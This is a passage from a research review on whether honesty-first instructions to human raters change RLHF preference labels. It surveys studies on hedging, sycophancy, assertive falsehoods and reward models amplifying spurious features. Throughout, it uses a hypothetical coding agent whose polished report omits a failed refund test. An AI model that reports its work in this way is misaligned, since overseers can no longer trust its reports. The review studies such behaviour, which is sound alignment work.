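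PRISM's raters also disliked both definitive opinions and answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering. These preferences can be consistent, because someone may want a model to discuss the arguments on a topic like abortion or religion in detail without taking a side. Neutrality about values is different from doubt about facts, so the −8 is weak evidence that people reward hedges. The labels for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, are harder to interpret because the win-rate change was positive both for hedging and tentative language (+3) and for a definitive answer "instead of hedging or refusing" (+9). Short descriptions like these evidently group together answers that raters treat differently.

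Most of the numbers in the table are unlikely to be due to chance. Movva and colleagues corrected for testing many features at once, and 15 of the 24 features in HH-RLHF were still statistically significant, along with 13 of 23 in PRISM, 12 of 25 on Reddit, 7 of 22 in Arena and 29 of 31 in Community Alignment. Within a dataset, the evidence for a feature grows roughly with its win-rate change times the square root of how common it is. By this measure, the uncertainty feature ranks first in HH-RLHF, and the features from Arena, PRISM and Reddit rank well within the significant group. The +1 in Community Alignment ranks second from last and is probably one of the two that were not significant.

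### A dislike of doubt, without a taste for certainty

Counting words avoids some of the ambiguity about evasion. *Relying on the Unreliable* searched human preference data for weakeners, which express doubt, and strengtheners, which express certainty. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. If the numbers of chosen and rejected texts were equal, raters chose about 47 of every 100 texts with a weakener. In pairwise comparisons, raters preferred texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners, and 9% less often than plain texts.

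This penalty looks smaller than the one in HH-RLHF, as we would expect if evasion accounts for part of the 14 points, although the two methods are too different for a precise comparison. Strengtheners gained nothing over plain wording, so raters seem to have disliked doubt without favoring certainty. If so, warning raters only about overconfident language may not fix the problem, and it would be better to tell them not to mark down a warranted "maybe".

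Reward models can exaggerate this dislike. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a set of comparisons with intended answers, and it scored the intended answer higher in 86% of them. But it was confidently wrong on three, all of which paired an admission of ignorance with a thorough-sounding answer that contained misleading information. The worst case asked how US presidential elections work. The honest reply was "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer. Perhaps you can Google it?" The other reply explained the Electoral College fluently but got the number of electors wrong, and it scored much higher. People wrote both replies, whereas the reward model had been trained only on replies from language models, so unfamiliar material may explain part of the mistake. The honest reply was also very unhelpful for such an easy question.

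### When principles agree

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) also studied existing labels, measuring how often raters in PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF went against a consensus among principles. GPT-4o judged every pair of answers against 21 principles, one at a time, and could declare no preference. A pair had a consensus if at least one principle favored one answer and none favored the other. The HH-RLHF raters chose against the consensus in 28.9% of such pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14.4% for overall preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety.

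The raters had never seen the principles, so these rates don't measure disobedience. Buyl and colleagues took the principles from a separate project and applied them to the finished labels. Some of the 28.9% may reflect GPT-4o's misjudgments, or pairs where only one of the 21 principles favored either response. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that shows only that it was consistent with its own verdicts.

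Buyl and colleagues give no separate rate for principles about honesty. Their nearest result is that, on pairs where principles conflicted, the HH-RLHF labels agreed most with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, while "be helpful" was among the lowest priorities. That order is natural in a task about harm, but it doesn't show whether the same people would choose an honest admission over a polished answer to an ordinary question.

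### OpenAI's two priority orders

OpenAI changed its instructions to raters partway through the InstructGPT project, which could have made a useful experiment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors to label data and carry out the main evaluations. While they labeled training data, OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about".

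OpenAI's evaluation guideline was more precise than Anthropic's. Raters could prefer a more helpful answer to a more truthful one only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. OpenAI defined truthfulness to include not misleading the user, so a rater who knew about the failed refund test could mark down the glossy billing report even though it contains no false sentence. The guideline also ruled out one kind of unwarranted hedge. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the premise, not reply that "It's not totally clear". For borderline cases, however, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so their own taste could still affect the labels.

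OpenAI doesn't report having anyone label the same pairs under both the helpfulness-first and truth-first instructions, so the effect of the switch is unknown. Under the truth-first instructions, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, although InstructGPT was trained on helpfulness-first labels. Helpfulness and truthfulness may rarely conflict in such comparisons, or the labelers may have kept judging much as they had before. All 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but that doesn't show that they followed the instructions.

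Results from the trained models don't settle the question either. Bai and colleagues found that their larger models improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and thought their models had become more honest "presumably" because raters were told to reward honesty. But most InstructGPT models also improved on TruthfulQA after training on labels from raters who put helpfulness first, so that kind of gain evidently doesn't require raters to put honesty first.

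OpenAI noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, possibly as a side effect of telling labelers to reward "epistemic humility". When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density. OpenAI suspects that labelers tended to reward hedges and that the reward model learned this preference. If so, the instruction changed labels by teaching raters to like hedges whether or not they were warranted.

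Anthropic had also praised humility, yet its raters tended to reject uncertain answers. The difference from OpenAI's result may have little to do with the wording of the instructions. OpenAI screened its labelers partly on how well their rankings agreed with its researchers', trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It also inferred the problem from the model's outputs, whereas the HH-RLHF result comes from the labels.

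### What a thousand labels can do

Even an instruction that changes few labels could have a large effect on a reward model. Movva and colleagues showed this for safety. In the Arena data, refusing a request was associated with a 31-point lower win rate. The pairs where this feature was strongest typically included a refusal and an unsafe answer, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs, then trained a small reward model on the altered data. The Arena releases contained roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering.

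On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, a model trained on the original labels scored 8.9%, and one trained with 1,000 of those labels flipped scored 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so training on the original labels had led the model to prefer the wrong answers. Accuracy in other areas, such as math and following instructions, did not change detectably. Flipping the same labels also rearranged Arena's leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and the scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

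An honesty-first instruction would probably have a smaller effect per label than the reversals by Movva and colleagues. They reversed the labels on all of the most extreme pairs they selected, while an instruction changes some raters' minds on some pairs. At the 13-point effect from the earlier worked example, it would take about 7,700 relevant labels to produce a net change of 1,000, and many of those would come from pairs with a weaker contrast between the answers. Movva and colleagues didn't run their test on honesty. That would require first finding the pairs in which a warranted admission of uncertainty lost to a confident error, and the uncertainty feature in HH-RLHF can't separate those admissions from evasive answers.

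## Do controlled experiments show that instructions or training change preference labels?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly gave half the raters an honesty-first instruction and compared the two halves' preference labels on the same text answers. Developers may have run such tests privately. The public evidence comes from experiments that either use text answers without an honesty instruction or randomize an instruction for a different kind of judgment.

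How developers think about guidelines may partly explain the gap. OpenAI described its InstructGPT labeling instructions as a way to align the model with its researchers' preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the extension model, because the raters extend the designers' judgment. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference labels.) A developer with this view will check whether raters agree with its researchers, but may see little point in paying a control group to work without the instructions.

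There is reason to expect an instruction to have some effect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled opinion when they start labeling, so they form one on the spot from cues in the context. A guideline is one such cue. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when experimenters swapped their preferences, which also suggests that many labels reflect weakly held preferences. But other cues, such as a confident tone, could sway those preferences too.

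### Near misses with text answers

*Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) is the closest study of text answers. Online workers saw two ChatGPT answers about a recent event that ChatGPT knew nothing about. The instructions explained that one answer admitted this and the other gave false information. Each of 71 people judged five pairs, and they chose the false answer in 247 of 355 cases (69.6%). Because the instructions had disclosed the falsehood, mistaken belief doesn't explain these choices, though it may explain why participants liked false answers in the refusal experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

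Another 80 people made the same kind of choice, then had to say whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true or false. A wrong reply meant a 30-second wait. This group chose the false answer 68.25% of the time, about one percentage point less than the group without the check. Because the groups were small, the check's actual effect could be anywhere from an eight-point decrease to a five-point increase.

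The check seemed to matter more in a parallel pair of experiments, where people chose between a plain answer and one that underlined its true statements and crossed out its false ones. The share who preferred the plain answer was 60% without the check and 51% with it. Marked answers make the check easier to pass, so people may have chosen them to avoid the wait. Choosing the admission of ignorance helped less with the check, because people already knew that the other answer was false.

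Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues recruited their groups separately and asked participants only which response they preferred, without telling anyone to put honesty first. Yet participants rated accurate answers as more important than confident but inaccurate ones, and some commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance. An honesty-first instruction would therefore have asked them to act on a value they already expressed. Giving that instruction to a random half of the participants would have provided the missing test of whether it changes preference labels.

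In UltraFeedback, an open dataset of about 61,000 pairs, the language models that wrote the answers were randomly assigned instructions, including one to be honest. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) uses this random assignment to measure how such an instruction changes a model's writing. The assignment can't show how an instruction changes human raters, because the rater didn't receive it and was GPT-4, not a person.

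Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, also changed the answers and left the raters' instructions alone. They asked 100 adults in Bangalore whose advice they would accept for a cold, a child's diarrhea and a headache. One chatbot followed clinical guidelines, and the other offered the antibiotics, antidiarrheal drugs or injections that local patients often expect. Most people preferred the second chatbot. The researchers then showed another 100 people a version of the guideline-based advice with a short explanation, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold. Preferences shifted toward the correct advice. The two groups were recruited in separate rounds, so participants were not randomly assigned to a version. Still, the result suggests that, besides instructing raters, developers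 could add explanations to less welcome answers.

### A delivery game with two rules

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest randomized test of instructions to raters. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid, rather than text answers. The vehicle gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Every other move loses one point on ordinary road or two on brick. A coin adds a point, and a roadblock subtracts one. Participants learned these values by playing, then chose the better path in each pair they were shown. Most paths were three moves long.

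The researchers tried to steer people toward one of two rules for choosing. Under the partial return rule, the better path is the one that has collected more points so far. Under the regret rule, it is the one that has given up fewer of the points the vehicle could have earned:

regret = best possible final score from the start − (points so far + best possible score from here on)

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination, with plain road all the way. Its best possible final score is 46, because the first four moves lose a point each and the fifth earns 50. Path A heads straight for the destination for three moves. It has −3 points so far and can still earn 49, so its regret is 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0. Path B goes three moves in the opposite direction and picks up a coin on the third. It has −2 points so far, but it is now eight moves away and can earn only 43 more, so its regret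 is 46 − (−2 + 43) = 5. Path B therefore has a partial return one point higher than path A's, even though its regret is five points worse.

Researchers are interested in these rules because a learning algorithm must be built on an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. If the algorithm is based on partial return but people judge by regret, it will infer the wrong values from honest labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore gave every group the same point values and tried to change only how people turned those values into choices. An honesty-first instruction has a similar aim when raters already care about truth but give more weight to polish.

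### Displaying, training and asking

The researchers tested three ways of influencing people's choices, each against a randomly assigned control group. In the display experiment, they showed the relevant number beside each path but didn't tell people to use it. In the training experiment, participants learned to calculate the number, studied a worked example, and practiced on 12 pairs with feedback. They were also told how not to choose. They then answered a question that stated the rule, such as "which path has the highest score so far?"

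The rewording experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return, the researchers asked which path "has better immediate outcomes", and for regret, which one "reflects better decision-making".

The table shows the share of labels that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers steered toward that rule. This share is roughly the compliance rate, and the difference between the groups corresponds to an instruction effect.

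| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people in the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train, then switch to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the number shifted their choices 27 points toward partial return and 20 toward regret. Training shifted choices 22 points toward partial return but only 7 toward regret, because the control group already chose in line with regret more than two-thirds of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that all four effects were statistically significant. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for partial return, about half the size of the training effect.

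The statistical tests treat labels from the same person as independent, which makes the small experiments look more precise than they are. Under the correlation assumed in the earlier power calculation, ten people giving 50 labels each provide about as much information as 145 independent labels. A 22-point shift would still be clear at that sample size, but shifts of 7 or 10 points might not be. Each group judged the same pairs of paths, which recovers some of the lost precision.

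The results are also harder to interpret because the researchers excluded people who did poorly on a comprehension survey or who ever preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. In the rewording experiment, this removed 33 of 60 people. In the training experiment, it removed nine of 19 from the control group and nine of 19 from the partial return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. The researchers replaced the people they removed, but the groups were no longer split purely at random. The control group had lost its least attentive members while the regret group had kept nearly everyone, so the comparison may understate the effect of training in regret. Developers also can't count on having such attentive raters, and rewording a question presumably has less effect on people who barely read it.

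Training also made participants less likely to answer "can't tell". Out of 500 pairs, the control group gave that answer 27 times, the regret group nine times and the partial return group three times. A guideline on how to weigh two virtues may likewise give raters less reason to call a tie.

The rules affected people's choices even when people didn't fully agree with them. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. This is encouraging for a developer whose raters privately prefer the polished answer. However, even with practice, feedback and a question that named the rule, about a quarter of labels did not match it. Some of these labels may have been for pairs where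 the two paths tied under the rule.

Most honesty guidelines fall between the training and the rewording that the researchers tested. A written guideline usually states its rule explicitly, unlike the hint in "better immediate outcomes", but it often comes without practice or feedback. The training experiment gave people the explicit question and the practice together, so we don't know how much the explicit question alone would have changed their labels. That comparison would be the most useful one for someone writing a guideline. Adding practice also takes more time and money. Participants took about twice as long when they had to learn a rule, and the researchers paid them $7.50 instead of $3.75.

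### Labels that follow the rule can still teach the wrong lesson

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained reward functions on the labels and tested whether a vehicle that maximized the learned rewards would play well. Labels from the display experiment led to good play more often than the control group's labels, but for partial return this advantage disappeared at the largest dataset size. Labels from people trained in regret also gave better results, while labels from people trained in partial return gave comparatively poor results, even though those people had followed the rule much more closely than the control group.

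The researchers attribute this to a weakness in the partial return rule. If the learner adds two points to the value of every move, two three-move paths each gain six points, so the difference between them stays the same and the labels fit equally well. But each ordinary move now earns a point instead of costing one, so a vehicle trained to maximize points can gain them by driving on without ever arriving. Pairs in which one path ends early can correct the mistake, because the shorter path gains less from the change, but only 72 of the 500 pairs were of this kind.

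Honesty guidelines could have a similar problem. If none of the response pairs includes an unwarranted hedge, even labels that follow the guidelines perfectly can't show whether the developer wants honesty or hedging.

### Transfer to a new game

A developer can't train raters on every kind of prompt, so raters have to apply what they learn to unfamiliar cases. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people can do this by teaching them a rule in the delivery game and then having them judge paths in a different game. In the new game, which had different point values, a spaceship crossed asteroid fields and picked up gold on its way to Earth.

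Partial return carried over well, with a 26-point shift. Regret did not carry over at all. The researchers suspect fatigue, because working out regret requires imagining the best possible continuation of each path, and participants had just learned a second game. Participants' ratings on seven-point scales fit this explanation. Those who had learned regret found it harder to stay focused (2.4, compared with 1.2 for partial return) and rated themselves worse at working out the number they had learned (4.6, compared with 6.0). They agreed with their rule more than the partial return group did, so disagreement doesn't explain the result.

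Limited room for improvement may also be part of the explanation. The control group in the new game already chose in line with regret 73% of the time, close to the rate people reached after training in the original game. The experiment therefore can't fully show whether the rule was too tiring to apply or most people already followed it by intuition.

Honesty-first instructions vary in the same way. Raters need little more than careful reading to follow "Choose the answer that discloses the failed test." To follow "Choose the answer whose doubts match how likely it is to be wrong," they have to estimate that likelihood for every claim. The spaceship result suggests that raters would find the second instruction harder to apply to new material, even if they strongly agreed with it.

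### A question that moved people toward the wrong rule

In the ordinary delivery game, moves have predictable results, so a good decision and a good outcome amount to the same thing. A follow-up experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to another tunnel at random, so a sensible gamble could end badly. One rule, regret, was based on the quality of the decision, and another on the outcome, including luck.

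Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would lead people to judge the outcome. Choices moved slightly in that direction, but the change was not statistically significant. The same question also shifted choices toward regret, the rule for judging decisions, and that change was significant. The question they wrote to encourage regret, about "better decision-making", had no significant effect. With ten people per group and several comparisons, the significant shift toward regret could be due to chance.

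The researchers had chosen their two original questions by proposing candidates, ranking them and voting, yet one of the two had no clear effect. People who write honesty guidelines face the same difficulty, as OpenAI's request for "epistemic humility" may have shown. Tests of a new instruction should therefore measure unintended changes, such as a rise in votes for bare refusals.

### From counting points to judging prose

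The delivery game shows that people will change their labels to follow a rule, at least when they can check which option it favors. Anyone who knows the point values can add up a path's score, and the paths contain no writing that could distract or persuade them. A rater who reads the two billing reports can't calculate a score like this. One report may also be more convincing, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators are less likely to spot factual errors in assertive answers.

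The two rules don't carry over to ordinary chat answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language model training treats an answer as a single step, where the differences between their rules effectively disappear. They expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks. The billing agent's work is closer to a longer task, because a rater could judge either the agent's decisions or the state it left the program in.

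The display experiment may have the most practical lesson. Printing a number beside each path shifted people's preferences by 20 to 27 points without any instruction to use it. Developers can't print a true honesty score beside an answer, but they can sometimes show raters the test log, the source document or the result of a fact check, which could help more than a better-worded guideline. However, most participants in the experiment by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues knew which answer was false and chose it anyway, so showing raters such evidence may not be enough.

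### Telling evaluators to look past style

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked online workers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or by GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. The evidence in this task is hard to see, and workers without training were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. When explaining their answers, they cited form, such as grammar, spelling and tone, almost twice as often as content.

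The researchers then tried three short kinds of training on new groups, with 130 people for each combination of training and type of text:

| Training | Accuracy | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $1.25 |
| Written instructions | 52% | $1.25 |
| Three practice texts, each with the answer and an explanation | 55% | $1.75 |
| The same practice texts, each paired with its human or machine counterpart | 53% | $2.25 |

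The written instructions resemble part of an honesty guideline. They told people that repetition and factual errors could help them identify machine text, while grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. The instructions raised accuracy by about two points, which was not statistically significant. Only practice with examples improved accuracy significantly, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The most expensive method, which let people compare human and machine texts side by side, did no better than practice on single texts.

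Examples changed what people paid attention to much more than they changed accuracy. In samples of 150 comments, the share of reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%, and the share about form fell from 47% to 33%. People also became more confident, choosing "definitely" over "possibly" about 65% of the time, up from 50%. They identified about 50% of the machine texts, up from 36%, but partly because they had become more willing to call any text machine-written. An honesty guideline could similarly lead raters to look for overconfidence and feel surer of their verdicts while becoming only slightly better at telling which answer is honest.

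The trained groups joined after the untrained one, so the comparison was not fully randomized, although the recruitment rules and the texts were the same. It also measured whether people could find a correct answer, while a preference label records which answer they favor. If an honesty-first instruction changes few labels, raters may be unwilling to follow it, or willing but unable to tell which answer it favors. The people Clark and colleagues studied had no obvious reason to ignore the advice about style, so their small improvement points to a lack of ability, which a firmer instruction would not fix.

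### Telling people that their choices train an AI

Raters may also change their choices because they know what the labels are for. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants responded to offers of $1 to $6 over 24 rounds. The offers supposedly came from other people or from an AI.

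In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 randomly chosen participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. The other 103 heard nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less), but the two groups did not detectably differ on fair offers. The researchers paid out 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost a participant at most 15 cents.

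To test whether participants simply wanted better offers for themselves later, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told one group that only other people would meet the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as people who expected to meet the AI themselves. This time, both training groups rejected somewhat more of the fair offers too, mainly those of $4.

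The researchers never asked anyone to be fair or explained what the AI would learn. Participants decided for themselves how an AI should behave and gave up money to promote that behavior. The fair choice is obvious in this game, but a rater who wants to train a good assistant might take "good" to mean either frank or agreeable. A statement of purpose such as "your choices will teach the model to report its failures" might clarify which is meant, but these experiments didn't test one.

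If an honesty-first passage mentions that the labels will train an AI and the control group's guideline doesn't, the comparison mixes the effect of the honesty-first rule with the effect of knowing the labels' purpose. Both groups should therefore receive the same notice about AI training. Treiman and colleagues gave their training groups an initial explanation, then showed them a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" on every round. A notice that raters read only once might have a smaller effect.

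Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five studies in which people changed their behavior to instill the routines they wanted in an AI. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. Participants kept seeking fair splits even after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained anything, WashU reports. If an honesty-first instruction has a similar aftereffect, raters who move from an honesty-first project to an ordinary one will keep applying some of the old standard. A study that gave raters the instruction and later withdrew it would then underestimate its effect, because the baseline labels would already have shifted.

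## Why do assertive and polished answers still win after the instruction?

In the delivery game, participants could check every choice with arithmetic, yet about a quarter of the trained groups' labels still didn't match the rule. Raters have more ways to depart from an instruction when they judge text answers. A rater who has read an honesty-first instruction may still choose the polished billing report because they give candor too little weight, misjudge which report is honest, or recognize the candid report but mark it down for the failure it admits.

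These causes need different remedies. Firmer wording can get raters to give candor more weight, but it won't help them notice an omission. A rater who reads the failing test as a sign of poor work needs to know that the other agent's work has the same flaw. A study's design sometimes rules out one cause. In the experiment by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, people knew which answer was false and chose it anyway, so they weren't misjudging it. Either they gave truth too little weight, or they marked down the admission of ignorance because it gave them nothing to use.

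### Too little weight on candor

Suppose, in an invented example, that a rater's choice between the billing reports depends on only two things. Candor is worth 0.2 to the candid report, and polish is worth 0.8 to the glossy one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the candid report wins

sigmoid(0.2 − 0.8) = sigmoid(−0.6) ≈ 35% of choices.

Now an honesty-first instruction triples the weight on candor:

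sigmoid(0.6 − 0.8) = sigmoid(−0.2) ≈ 45%.

This effect is real, and an experiment with about 370 independent labels per group would probably detect it. But labelers still prefer the polished report most of the time, and a reward model trained on their labels would still score it higher. The instruction would have to more than quadruple the original weight to reverse that.

The numbers are invented, but their scale is plausible. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features and fitted the kind of regression that Li and colleagues later used on arena votes. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Being truthful and matching the user's beliefs both helped. A weight of 0.2 corresponds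 to a 55% chance of winning, five points above even. But polish combines several features. An answer that is slightly more authoritative, engaging, persuasive and structured than its rival could gain 0.2 for each, or 0.8 in total, even if raters valued none of these features more than truth.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo compared the scores that one group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts with the errors that another group found in them. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. The first group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and the second marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. A regression estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, and that factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much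 less.

Some of that leniency may come from not noticing errors. Crowdworkers agreed closely on which texts were refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on which contained factual errors (0.64), because refusals are obvious and facts take work to check. Such a regression doesn't show whether people missed an error or noticed it and didn't mind.

Even when raters have the right priorities, a reward model trained on their labels can learn the wrong ones, because a label records which answer won but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a deliberately artificial case. They trained a language model to write good answers that mentioned "AI" and poorer answers that didn't, and GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI"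 79.4% of the time, but a reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Human raters produced similarly lopsided labels. Only the chosen answer had the keyword in 36% of pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in 1.3%.

Polish could spread in the same way. If the polished answers in a dataset are usually better, a reward model may learn to favor polish even if the raters never cared about it. When Hahm and colleagues made answer quality unrelated to the keyword, training no longer amplified the keyword. A developer who wants an honesty-first instruction to affect the reward model therefore needs plenty of pairs in which the plainer answer is better.

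### Misjudging which answer is honest

Raters can also credit the wrong answer for candor. Suppose a third of raters mistake the glossy report, which confidently describes running the full test suite, for the more candid one. For them, candor and polish both favor the glossy report. Tripling the weight on candor lowers the candid report's chance of winning with these raters from sigmoid(−0.2 − 0.8) ≈ 27% to sigmoid(−0.6 − 0.8) ≈ 20%. Across all raters, the candid report's share rises only from 33% to 37%, so the instruction effect shrinks from ten points to four. If half of the raters make this mistake, the effect is only about one point.

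The best evidence that assertive wording causes such mistakes comes from a second experiment by Hosking and colleagues. They had five language models write 1,500 answers, some with hidden instructions about style. One instruction asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answer, another told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and others asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully marked a sample of 300 answers themselves as an estimate of the truth. The table leaves out refusals. An inconsistency is an answer that misrepresents something in the prompt.

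| Requested style | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the authors | Inconsistencies found by crowdworkers | Inconsistencies found by the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers flagged factual errors about three times as often in uncertain answers as in assertive ones, whereas the authors found half as many in the uncertain answers as in the assertive ones. The uncertain answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. In the assertive answers, crowdworkers flagged less than a tenth as many factual errors as the authors did. Their task was only to report errors, and the guidelines told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so they were not weighing truth against polish.

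The authors' own ratings, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased, are an imperfect standard. They knew what they were testing and could recognize assertive answers, so they may have checked those answers more closely for errors. Their sample works out at about 60 answers per style, so 24.6% and 12.5% are roughly 14 and 6 flawed answers. They also generally kept the crowdworkers' majority verdict on each answer, so an error that only one crowdworker in four spotted would not count. The gap between crowdworkers and authors on assertive answers is too wide for these problems to explain easily, but they cast much more doubt on the claim that assertive answers really contained more errors.

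Overall impressions also affected judgments of fact. In the first experiment, the researchers included some responses to a different prompt as an attention check. Crowdworkers marked these texts as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false and the guidelines said a factual error was an error "regardless of what the request said". Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide whether an answer is good and then judge its details accordingly. If so, a rater impressed by the glossy report may sincerely rate it as the more honest one.

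Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show how much assertiveness raises a score, because good answers may sound more assured. Even at the same level of quality, though, Cohere's Command 52B came across as less assertive than Meta's Llama 2 13B.

An answer can also sound confident without expressing certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants relied on plain statements such as "The answer is (A)" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. An agent that doesn't mention the failing test can therefore sound sure of its work without claiming that every test passed.

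### Convincing falsehoods

Some wrong answers are persuasive because of their arguments as well as their tone. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, including the claims that sound travels through a vacuum and that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States. They sorted these into eight difficulty levels by how likely Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, rated each to be true. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained the mistake, while the other agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

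Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers were not the users in the prompts, so the agreeable answer didn't flatter them, and many who chose it probably believed it.

An honesty-first instruction can increase the weight a judge gives to truth without supplying the knowledge needed to recognize it. The same study includes a rough machine counterpart of such an instruction. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to agree with users. The chosen answer went along with the misconception about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation improved the reward model's choices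 somewhat, but across all the misconceptions they still fell far short of the ideal judge's.

These findings date from 2023, and a larger study from Meta suggests they don't reflect a general taste for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more validating answer was chosen than the less validating one.

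| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because agreeing with a valid claim is correct. In Chatbot Arena, however, people strongly favored answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. Arena voters write their own prompts, so these answers often support the voter's own view. Voters more likely chose them because they prefer being agreed with to being corrected than because they can't tell valid claims from invalid ones. Firmer instructions might help, but arena voters don't receive any.

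HH-RLHF's raters, whom Anthropic had told to value honesty, favored validation of such claims only slightly. Their preference for validating answers also fell from 12.5 points when little was at stake to 2.9 when the stakes were high, while arena voters' preference rose from 7.8 to 16.3. Anthropic's instructions may not explain these results, because Community Alignment's raters, who were choosing among answers written to express diverse values, favored validation even less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrasts partly to differences in who the raters were and what each project asked of them.

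### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

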